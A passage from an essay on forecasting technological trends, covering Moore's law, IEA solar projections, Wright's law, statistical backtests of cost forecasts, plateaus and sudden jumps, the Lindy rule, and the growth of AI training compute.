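The industry also used the trend as a plan, and Gelsinger called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. A chipmaker needs new printing machines, materials and design software to be ready at the same time, and with a shared timetable each supplier knows what to deliver and when. According to the roadmap's 2001 edition, companies treated its figures as targets to beat, so the figures quickly went out of date.

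Clock speed is a useful test of that idea because the same roadmap set targets for it, and the largest chipmaker had publicly committed to 10 GHz and more. Clock speed plateaued despite these targets. Planning to a trend can coordinate investment and speed up progress where engineers have a workable next step, but it could not reduce transistor leakage.

### Failed announcements of the end

Many warnings that Moore's law was about to end came from inside the industry. In 1999 Paul Packan, an Intel scientist, wrote in *Science* that there were no known solutions to several problems only a few years ahead. The industry's roadmap marked such requirements in red and called them a "red brick wall". Kahng's slides define a red brick as a requirement with no known solution or, alternatively, as one that needs billions of dollars of research, and the second definition proved more accurate.

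The roadmaps also repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred. The 1994 edition forecast a new generation every three years, but one arrived every two years. The 2001 edition predicted a three-year cycle for memory chips, and Kahng noted that the roadmap had said this before. Slides from Intel show that the area of its test memory cells fell from 2.45 square micrometres in March 2000 to 0.346 in January 2006, halving every 2.1 years.

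### Whether Moore's law still holds

The slowdown eventually came. Intel had planned its 10-nanometre generation for 2016 but did not produce it in volume until 2019, and the industry stopped publishing the ITRS roadmap in 2016. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead. Gelsinger, by then running Intel, said the same month that it was alive and well. In late 2023 he said the doubling time was closer to three years.

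Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion transistors. From the Pentium 4 of 2000 to the B200, the transistor count doubled every 1.96 years, exactly the rate Gelsinger calculated in 2001 for Intel's processors since 1971. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, with a combined area more than seven times that of the Pentium 4. The number of transistors per unit of area doubled about every 2.6 years.

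The shrinking of memory cells has slowed more. Intel's cell, which went into production in late 2007, had an area of 0.346 square micrometres. By 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was making cells of 0.021 square micrometres, so the area had halved about every three years. The cells in TSMC's next generation, around 2023, were barely smaller.

Moore's original measure was cost, which chipmakers rarely publish. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, estimated in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling with the generation introduced around 2012. Manufacturers dispute such estimates, but if Shah is right, twice as many transistors now cost nearly twice as much. HPCDan's 2011 essay *Nothing Lasts Forever* had already pointed out that supercomputers were improving faster than individual processors largely because they were getting bigger. Its author did not consider this sustainable,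 and AI training runs have since grown partly in the same way.

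## Solar power and the forecasters who expected it to level off

For most of this century, the best-known projections of solar power showed yearly installations levelling off almost at once, while actual installations kept rising. The forecasters were vaguer about what would stop growth than the engineers who warned that Moore's law was ending, who could usually name the obstacle.

### Fifteen years of projections

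The projections come from the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. They give solar capacity, the power that panels deliver in full sun, in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor delivers about 1 GW.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the projections against actual installations in a chart he has updated over the years. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) quotes his conclusion that every Outlook since 2002 had assumed the industry "would hardly grow or even contract".

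The table below compares projections from the agency's central scenario with what happened. The figures for China come from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010*. Figures from later editions come from ScienceAlert, PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot*, and three pv magazine articles, *EuPD Research* (2011), *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

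| Edition | Projection | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | China has 13 GW in 2020 | about 250 GW | IEA |
| 2010 | China has 80 GW in 2035 | passed in early 2017 | IEA |
| 2011 | World generates 740 terawatt-hours in 2035 | passed in 2020 | pv magazine |
| 2012 | World has just over 600 GW in 2035 | passed by early 2020 | pv magazine |
| 2014 | World has 930 GW in 2040 | passed in 2022 | PV Tech |
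| 2015 | World adds about 50 GW a year, then less | about 75 GW added in 2016 | ScienceAlert |
| 2018 | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024 | pv magazine |

The outcome figures are approximate because some statistics count the panels' peak output and others count the smaller output that reaches the grid. This difference is far too small to explain the forecasters' errors.

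In 2012, the agency cautiously projected that capacity would grow from 67 GW in 2011 to 600 GW in 2035. That is an average of 22 GW a year, less than the roughly 30 GW the world had already added in 2011. The projected growth rate was 9.6% a year, which doubles capacity every 7.6 years. Capacity reached 1,852 GW in 2024, doubling every 2.7 years on average.

A simple exponential forecast would also have been wrong. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) calculate that energy from solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year over three decades. If capacity had grown at that rate from 2011, it would have reached about 7,700 GW in 2024, four times the actual figure. At the agency's rate, it would have reached 220 GW, about an eighth of the actual figure. Percentage growth had slowed, as it does on an S-curve, but yearly additions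 were still rising.

Solar deployment grew unevenly. Yearly additions barely rose in 2012 or in 2018, so a forecaster who relied only on the latest figures would twice have seen what looked like the start of a plateau. Astral Codex Ten, which cites the solar projections as an example of people expecting a trend to flatten too soon, is wrong to say that deployment grew at the same rate every year.

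### Scenarios and forecasts

The agency maintains that the Outlook contains no forecasts. In pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), a critic paraphrases the agency's position as saying that any apparent error comes from treating a scenario as a forecast. The central scenario, then called New Policies and now Stated Policies, assumed that governments would keep existing policies and cautiously carry out what they had recently announced. If a government later adopts a stronger policy, the scenario has not failed on its own terms. This defence has some merit, because governments did adopt stronger policies, most importantly in China.

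The 2010 Outlook also included a scenario in which governments did enough to have an even chance of limiting global warming to 2°C. In that scenario, China had 15 GW of solar capacity in 2020, just 2 GW more than in the central one. Even a drastic change in policy made little difference, which suggests that under the assumptions in the agency's model, solar power was too expensive to be worth building.

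A more recent scenario had the same problem. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, looked at the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. In it, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, only 11% above the 593 GW that the world added in 2024. The researchers advocate energy systems that run entirely on renewables, so they have a stake in the argument. But they also found that the agency's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, and that the large errors were in new, fast-growing technologies.

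Koomey argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the scenarios contradict themselves. The agency seemed to assume that policy was the main cause of solar growth. But if existing policies had produced rapid growth for a decade, keeping them in place should have produced more growth rather than a sudden halt. He suspects that the model arbitrarily limited how much solar power a grid could absorb.

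The agency also publishes market reports that really are forecasts, and these were too low as well:

- In May 2021 it raised its forecast for growth in wind and solar power by 25% after only six months, as Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reported. It expected nearly 40% more growth in 2021 than it had a year earlier, although the earlier forecast dated from the first months of the pandemic.
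- Its forecast for all renewables rose by 76% in two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.
- It expected 162 GW of new solar capacity in 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, but the world added about 240 GW.

Commercial forecasters made the same mistake. PV Tech reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW of solar additions in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW. The firm acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it. Unlike the agency, it had no rule about which policies to assume that could explain the low forecasts.

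The agency has since raised its projections for solar power a great deal. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that by 2024 the agency was projecting that solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. In 2022, the agency's stated-policies scenario had 3,020 GW of solar capacity in 2030. In 2025, it forecast that the world would add 3,600 GW between 2025 and 2030, which would bring the total to about 5,500 GW.

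The newest projections, though, again have yearly additions staying flat. The 2025 Outlook projects average additions of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency's market forecast has additions approaching 600 GW in 2025 and then dipping slightly from 2026 to 2028, partly because of a slowdown in China. There are specific reasons for caution this time, since both China and the United States reduced support for solar power in 2025. The agency's poor record is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it does not show that additions will keep rising.

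### Wright's law

Solar power kept growing largely because it kept getting cheaper, and its cost has followed a fairly regular path. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the number built doubled. The general form of Wright's law is

c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, c₁ the cost of the first unit and b a constant. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If that factor is 0.8, b is 0.32 and the cost falls by 20% per doubling, a percentage that economists call the learning rate.

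| Doublings | Cumulative production | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11% |

Ten doublings cut the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original. Starting from one unit, the first five doublings take 31 more units and the last five take 992. An industry's costs therefore fall by a steady percentage each year only if it grows exponentially.

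Wagenvoort reports that early studies put the learning rate for solar power between 17 and 26%, and that later work narrowed this to between 20 and 24%. After ten doublings, a learning rate of 17% leaves 16% of the original cost, while a rate of 26% leaves 5%.

The law also shows why projections of flat annual additions were wrong. The world had roughly 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018. If it had then added a constant 100 GW a year, the total would have doubled in five years and doubled again in another ten. With costs falling 20% per doubling, panels would have become 36% cheaper over those fifteen years. Koomey asks why panels that much cheaper would not sell in larger numbers.

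### Whether production makes panels cheaper

The cost of solar panels can fall as production grows without the growth causing the fall. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so falling costs also increase production. Both could depend on something else, such as research that would have gone ahead anyway.

Past data often cannot show whether costs depend on cumulative production or only on time. Suppose that production grows by 30% a year and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, as under Wright's law. Cumulative production then doubles every 2.6 years, and costs fall by 8% a year. The same figures fit a rule under which costs fall by 8% a year however much anyone produces. If governments paid for more panels, costs would fall sooner under Wright's law but not under the rule based on time.

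Way and colleagues take a middle position. They write that cumulative production does not directly lower costs, but is a convenient measure because it rises along with things that do, such as effort and research. They prefer Wright's law because it allows greater effort to lower costs further. They also mention some evidence that technologies keep improving after their sales level off, which favours the rule based on time. When they repeated their calculations with that rule, their main conclusions about energy costs changed little.

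Increasing production is not enough by itself to lower costs. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago, despite an enormous increase in cumulative production. Better drilling and mining have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits.

### Forecasting costs with error bars

Way and colleagues turned Wright's law into a forecast with a stated margin of error. They used a technology's past data to estimate its learning rate and how much its costs had varied around the trend. They then chose a path for future production and simulated many possible cost paths for that production. The range of results widens with time and is wider for technologies with short or erratic histories.

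The method had already passed a backtest on 50 technologies. Researchers chose dates in the past, gave the method only the data available at each date, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. When Way and colleagues applied it to past data for solar, wind and batteries, most of the actual costs fell within the 95% range.

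For these energy technologies, however, they gave the method the actual production figures for the years it was forecasting. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess how many panels people would buy by 2020. The backtest therefore supports Wright's law as a way to predict cost from production, but it does not address how to forecast panel sales, which the agency got wrong.

Most energy models did poorly even on cost. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 by nine teams whose models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. On average, the teams expected the investment cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6% a year, and none expected as much as 6%. It actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a total fall of 23%, compared with an actual fall of 80%.

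Many of these models also used Wright's law, but the modellers added a floor below which costs could not fall. Way and colleagues found no empirical support for such floors, and actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. In one comparison that Wagenvoort cites, nearly all the major models projected that a solar plant would cost around €1 per watt or more in 2050, although the average in 2019 was already €0.995. A cost floor, like the ceiling of an S-curve, can largely determine a long-range forecast even when it has almost no basis in the data.

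The forecasts by Way and colleagues have wide ranges. If the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

Solar panel prices rose in 2021 and 2022, when polysilicon, their main raw material, was scarce. They roughly halved in 2023 and fell further in 2024, to about 10 US cents per watt. Part of that drop came from overcapacity in China, where large manufacturers were selling at a loss, so the drop in prices overstates the fall in production costs. The cost of electricity from new solar plants is a better guide because it also includes installation and finance. It fell by between a quarter and a third from 2020 to 2024. Capacity grew about 2.5-fold in those years, which is 1.3 doublings, so a learning rate of 20 to 24% predicts a fall of 26 to 31%.

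### Correcting the bias in fitted S-curves

The agency's projections came from a large model of energy markets, but fitting an S-curve to solar capacity would probably also have produced forecasts that were too low, because fits to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling, as Wagenvoort found. His 2026 Oxford thesis also offers a correction. It generates artificial S-curves with the same growth rate and noise as the real data, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall below the true ones, and raises the original estimate accordingly. In simulations with data up to 5% of the ceiling, this brought the typical estimate close to the true ceiling.

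The correction gives about 9,000 GW of solar capacity in 2030 when applied to data from 1975 to 2024. If the world added 600 GW in 2025, it would have to add an average of about 1,300 GW a year from 2026 to 2030 to reach that total. That looks unlikely unless growth soon speeds up again. The solar data are about five times as noisy as the artificial data in the main simulations, and the correction works less well on noisy data. Wagenvoort presents the 9,000 GW figure as an illustration of the method rather than a firm forecast.

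His other method relies less on the solar data, combining them with the typical growth patterns of 120 past technologies. Its middle forecast for 2050 is that solar panels will supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000. The method does not give high forecasts for all renewables. Its middle forecast for wind is only 5,000, below many of the scenarios that climate scientists use to study how to limit warming.

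Wagenvoort's review of earlier research shows that different teams have used the growth of the same renewable technologies to predict both slow and rapid transitions, depending on the curve they chose and what they assumed about its ceiling.

### Why nuclear power did not get cheaper

According to Way and colleagues, nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar power has in recent decades. Early in the 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. A forecaster who predicted a plateau instead of extending the growth curve would have been right in this case.

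Unlike solar panels, nuclear reactors have usually become more expensive to build. After inflation, American reactors completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt as those completed in the early 1970s. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Costs also rose in France, though much less, even though the French built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. In South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another, reported costs fell.

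The size of the product accounts for part of the difference. Wagenvoort cites an argument by Wilson and colleagues that small, modular technologies suit mass production and rapid learning better than bulky ones. The world installed about a billion solar panels in 2024, at around 550 watts each, but has built fewer than 700 power reactors in its history. A panel factory can test a change within weeks and apply it to millions of units, but a reactor takes years to build, so work on the next few often starts before engineers can learn from the first.

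Much of a reactor also has to be built on site, where a delay in one task holds up many others while interest on the loans accumulates. American regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so builders had to redo finished work. The changes made later reactors a different product that was harder to build, whereas solar panels still do the same job.

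Measured learning rates broadly fit the argument about size. They are about 20% for batteries and 10 to 15% for wind turbines, which are much larger than panels but still come in repeated units. But size cannot explain why South Korea's experience differed from the United States'.

A forecaster in 1980 could not have told nuclear and solar power apart by their growth curves alone. Costs would have been more informative, since reactors were already getting more expensive while solar panels, then a costly niche product, were getting cheaper.

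## What tests across many technologies show

People still discuss the airspeed record because it stopped rising abruptly, and solar and nuclear power because their costs moved in opposite directions. Cases chosen for such reasons can show how a trend breaks, but not how often this happens. To find that out, researchers have collected data on dozens of technologies and applied the same forecasting methods to all of them.

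### Six rules and 62 technologies

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each series covers 10 to 39 years without a gap. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, which allowed them to compare very different products but ignores changes in quality.

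They tested six rules from earlier research, which differ in what they assume cost depends on.

| Rule | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best, by a small margin |
| Wright's law, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright's law |
| Moore's law, general form | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worst at short horizons |
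| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Close fit to past data, poor forecasts |

They backtested each rule from every possible starting year, forecasting the cost in every later year. The Nordhaus rule did so badly that they dropped it, which left 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

For a typical technology, a ten-year forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of almost three. The square root of the error, measured in base-10 logarithms, started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 with each year of the forecast. At ten years it was 0.42. The square of 0.42 is 0.18, and 10^0.18 is about 1.5.

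The choice of rule made little difference to these errors, which varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The Wright's law forecasts used the actual production figures, as those of Way and colleagues did later. Without these figures, the small lead of Wright's law over Moore's law might have disappeared.

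The two laws did about equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series, which makes them hard to tell apart, as with solar power. Nagy and colleagues point out that their database had too few technologies with non-exponential production growth to separate the two. Lafond and his colleagues later compared the laws in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that they usually failed together. When one forecast was much too high, the other was usually too high by a similar amount.

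### Cost as a random walk

A forecast is more useful if it comes with a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple model in which the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the steady yearly change in y) and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. If μ is −0.10, costs fall by about 10% in an average year.

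In a random walk, a shock to the cost is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. When a line is fitted and the data are treated as scatter around it, one expensive year has no effect on the next, and the forecast starts from the line. Nagy and colleagues used a fitted line to forecast the cost of solar electricity. Their forecast dropped sharply in the first year because recent prices had risen above the line.

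Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by dividing the total change over the past m years by m. Only the first and last values affect the estimate, as in the two-point forecast of the airspeed record.

A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks occur in each of the τ years. Each has variance σ², so together they have variance σ²τ.
- The estimated drift is wrong. An average of m yearly changes has variance σ²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m.

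The past shocks that distort the drift are independent of the future ones, so the variances add up:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose σ is 0.15 and a forecaster uses 20 yearly changes to forecast ten years ahead. The bracket is then 10 + 100/20, or 15. The variance is 0.0225 × 15, or about 0.34, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.58. Since y is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall between the forecast divided by 1.8 and the forecast multiplied by 1.8. With a drift of −0.10, the forecast cost is 37% of today's level, and the two-thirds range runs from 21% to 66%.

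The first term is larger at short horizons and the second at long ones. They are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data go back (τ = m).

### Good and bad years in a row

When Farmer and Lafond tested this formula, the average squared error was about twice the predicted value. One reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Yearly averages can also create such runs artificially, because a mid-year price change affects the averages for both that year and the next.

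They therefore let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the following year. If σ is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the formula becomes

error variance = σ²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

When θ is zero, this formula reduces to the earlier one. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63. The table gives the one-standard-deviation factor for σ = 0.15 and m = 20.

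| Years ahead | No correlation | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

They chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the errors in their backtest, so the close match is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ for each technology separately and took a weighted average, they got only 0.25, too low to explain the errors. Still, a single value matched the errors at nearly all horizons from one to twenty years, which choosing θ to fit them did not guarantee.

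### The backtest and its gaps

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They based each forecast on the last five yearly changes, so that even short series could provide many tests. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. With the correction for correlated noise, the errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, and large errors were about as common as expected. Forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate. Beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though fewer technologies had enough data for that test.

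Fast-improving technologies were also less predictable. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, with yearly shocks of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, and a typical yearly shock multiplied or divided the cost by 2.3.

As a demonstration, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels, which was 82 US cents per watt in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes, and put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correction for correlated noise, the estimate would be about 1%.

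The same calculation gives a central forecast of 27 cents for 2024. The actual price was about 10 cents, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 money, which is 1.7 standard deviations below the forecast. That is within the 95% range, but it would have been outside that range without the correction.

The model has no ceiling, and its drift never changes. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break. They reply that their data include several breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them. This is a reasonable defence as far as the sample goes, but the sample favours trends that continued:

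- They selected the 53 technologies by looking at each complete series, including the years that the forecasts were meant to predict. A technology that improved at first and then stalled or became more expensive was more likely to be excluded. Nuclear power was one of the 13 they removed.
- Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series end just before the oil crisis of 1973 made many chemicals more expensive.

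The airspeed record tests the model on a trend that stopped. From the end of 1920 to the end of 1965, the yearly changes in the logarithm of the official record had a standard deviation of about 0.07. Applied to those 45 changes, with θ at 0.63, the model gives a central forecast of 3,700 mph for 1976 and a 95% range of about 1,800 to 7,600 mph. The actual record, 2,193 mph, is inside that range. For 2026, the range is roughly 5,000 to 500,000 mph, but the record is still 2,193 mph. The comparison is rough because a random walk, unlike a record, can fall. It suggests that the error bars can cover a plateau of about a decade, but that a sixty-year plateau is far outside them.

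The random walk does not suit every measure either. Howell, Berleant and colleagues (2021), in *Is technological progress a random walk?*, studied how long spacecraft sent to other worlds since 1959 kept working. Their tests suggested that lifespans scatter around a steady trend, so shocks do not accumulate. The evidence is not strong (p = 0.047 in the main test), but the result is plausible because a probe that fails early does not shorten the life of the next one, whereas a factory starts each year with the equipment and costs it already has.

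Farmer and Lafond applied their error formula only to costs, and thought production was more likely to stray from an exponential. In an appendix they still extrapolated the growth of solar energy, without error bars, and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only around a fifth of the energy people use. Their extrapolation of solar production was several times too high, even though solar prices fell faster than they had forecast.

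### Plateaus in eleven series

Research on plateaus is much less rigorous. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) reviews 11 series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the length of bridges and the land speed record. It counts 23 periods of progress, which lasted from 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

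Most of the plateaus ended. The land speed record stalled for 12 years from 1909, for 24 from 1939 and for 27 from 1970, and rose again each time. The longest bridge span began to grow again after 45 years without an increase from 1937. Even trends that had been rising fast could stall. In the 16 years before 1976, lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by a factor of ten billion, but the record then did not rise for 19 years.

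These averages are imprecise. The review's author, Jeffrey Heninger, looked for visible changes in the graphs and did no statistical analysis. In two of the 18 plateaus, the energy of particle accelerators kept growing, but more slowly. Other plateaus, such as the one for tractors, were still going on when the data ended, so their full length is unknown. The series came from a 1981 book and from AI Impacts' earlier work, so they are not a random sample of technologies. They do not include the airspeed record, whose fifty years without an increase would be the second-longest plateau on the list.

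The review suggests several causes for the plateaus, including physical limits, regulation and a basic design that engineers have already perfected. Demand can also change. For example, farmers have less reason to pay for an efficient tractor when fuel is cheap. Several of the plateaus include the Second World War, when governments moved researchers to other work.

### Sudden jumps

A trend can also break upwards. Grace (2020) summarised a search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, or 38 by the count on the project's main page. The researchers compared each new value with an extension of the earlier trend and expressed the difference in years of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been growing by 2 a year, stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that gain of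 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

Ten events moved some measure more than 100 years ahead of a clear earlier trend. They include nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Another five events moved a measure 10 to 100 years ahead of a clear trend. A further 48 events produced jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too irregular for the jumps to be surprising.

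Some of these jumps came from gradual progress in something else. Aircraft became faster and flew further year by year, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop. By then aircraft were much faster than ships, so the average speed of the fastest crossing rose about fourfold at once. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of aircraft, but not by fitting a curve to the speed of ocean liners.

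The choice of measure also matters. The telegraph cable of 1858 was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

Whether a technology seems to jump ahead of its trend can depend on the curve fitted to earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But a hyperbola fit the warship sizes more closely, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

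AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They also used their own judgment to decide what the earlier trend had been and whether a jump clearly departed from it. The LessWrong essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* offers a rough correction. Of its 50 technologies, 12 seem to have had a big jump, and the essay assumes that a third of those would survive closer study, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

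Grace also noticed that jumps tended to come with changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should reconsider the slope of the old trend line as well as moving it upwards.

### The Lindy rule

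Some trends have no useful history of similar cases. If a forecaster also doesn't understand the process behind such a trend, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommends defaulting to what he calls Lindy's Law. Under this rule, a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the forecaster is looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the trend is p years old. It will last at least t more years if its total life is at least p + t years, which means that the share already passed is at most p/(p + t). Because all shares are equally likely, the chance of this is

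chance of lasting t more years = p/(p + t)

When t equals p, the chance is 50%.

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves the 22% chance he gives of it ending sooner. He also mentions starting from the first GPT model, which he dates to 2017 (OpenAI released it in 2018). Counting from 2017 lowers the chance of an end within two years to 18%.

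He writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because p/(p + t) falls so slowly that very long-lasting trends keep raising the average. Even if no trend could last more than another thousand years, the mean for a seven-year-old trend would be about 35 years. A seven-year-old trend has a 90% chance of lasting between four months and 133 years more.

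The answer depends largely on the start date, and a forecaster looking at the airspeed record in 1965 could have chosen from several start dates. The table gives the chance that the trend would end by 1976.

| Start of the trend | Age in 1965 (years) | Chance of ending by 1976 | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906, first official record | 59 | 16% | 2024 |
| 1945, first official jet record | 20 | 35% | 1985 |
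| 1956, Fairey Delta 2 | 9 | 55% | 1974 |

Both 1906 and 1956 are defensible dates to count from. Alexander advises counting from the last time the trend changed shape. That would favour 1956 on an ordinary graph, but the change that year is much smaller on a logarithmic one. The trend ended almost immediately. The chance of it ending within a single year was 2% counting from 1906 and 10% counting from 1956.

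The assumption that we are observing a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people often ask how long a trend will last in response to a new record or because progress seems to be faltering. An engineer in 1965 who knew that the Blackbirds were already close to their temperature limit had a better basis for a forecast than the age of the trend.

The rule should also apply to plateaus, and AI Impacts' list is enough for a small test. If the rule is right, half of the plateaus that reach a given age should reach twice that age.

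| Plateaus that lasted at least | Number | Of these, lasted at least twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| 10 years | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| 20 years | 8 | 3 (38%) |

The share falls as plateaus get older, as one would expect if a plateau had about the same chance of ending each year, whatever its age. The sample is far too small to settle the matter, especially as some plateaus had not ended when the data ended. But a constant chance of ending and the Lindy rule give quite different forecasts for periods of progress. If these periods last 20 years on average and have the same chance of ending each year, their chance of ending within two years is about 10% at any age. Under the Lindy rule, it is 22% for a trend that is seven years old and 3% for one that is 59.

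## AI training compute and the 2018 trend

Growth in AI training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, also slowed soon after people noticed the trend. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold.

### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

The trend runs from AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. AlexNet's makers trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumes in its methods appendix that the chips ran at a third of that speed, which gives a total of 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). At 300,000 times as much, AlphaGo Zero's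 total is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the overall rise.

The sample consisted of well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, but some important work used far less. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 1/20,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI later added older models going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

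OpenAI thought the pace could last several more years, because companies could afford many more chips, but that cost would eventually limit it. It did not say when the trend would end.

### The same pace extended to 2025

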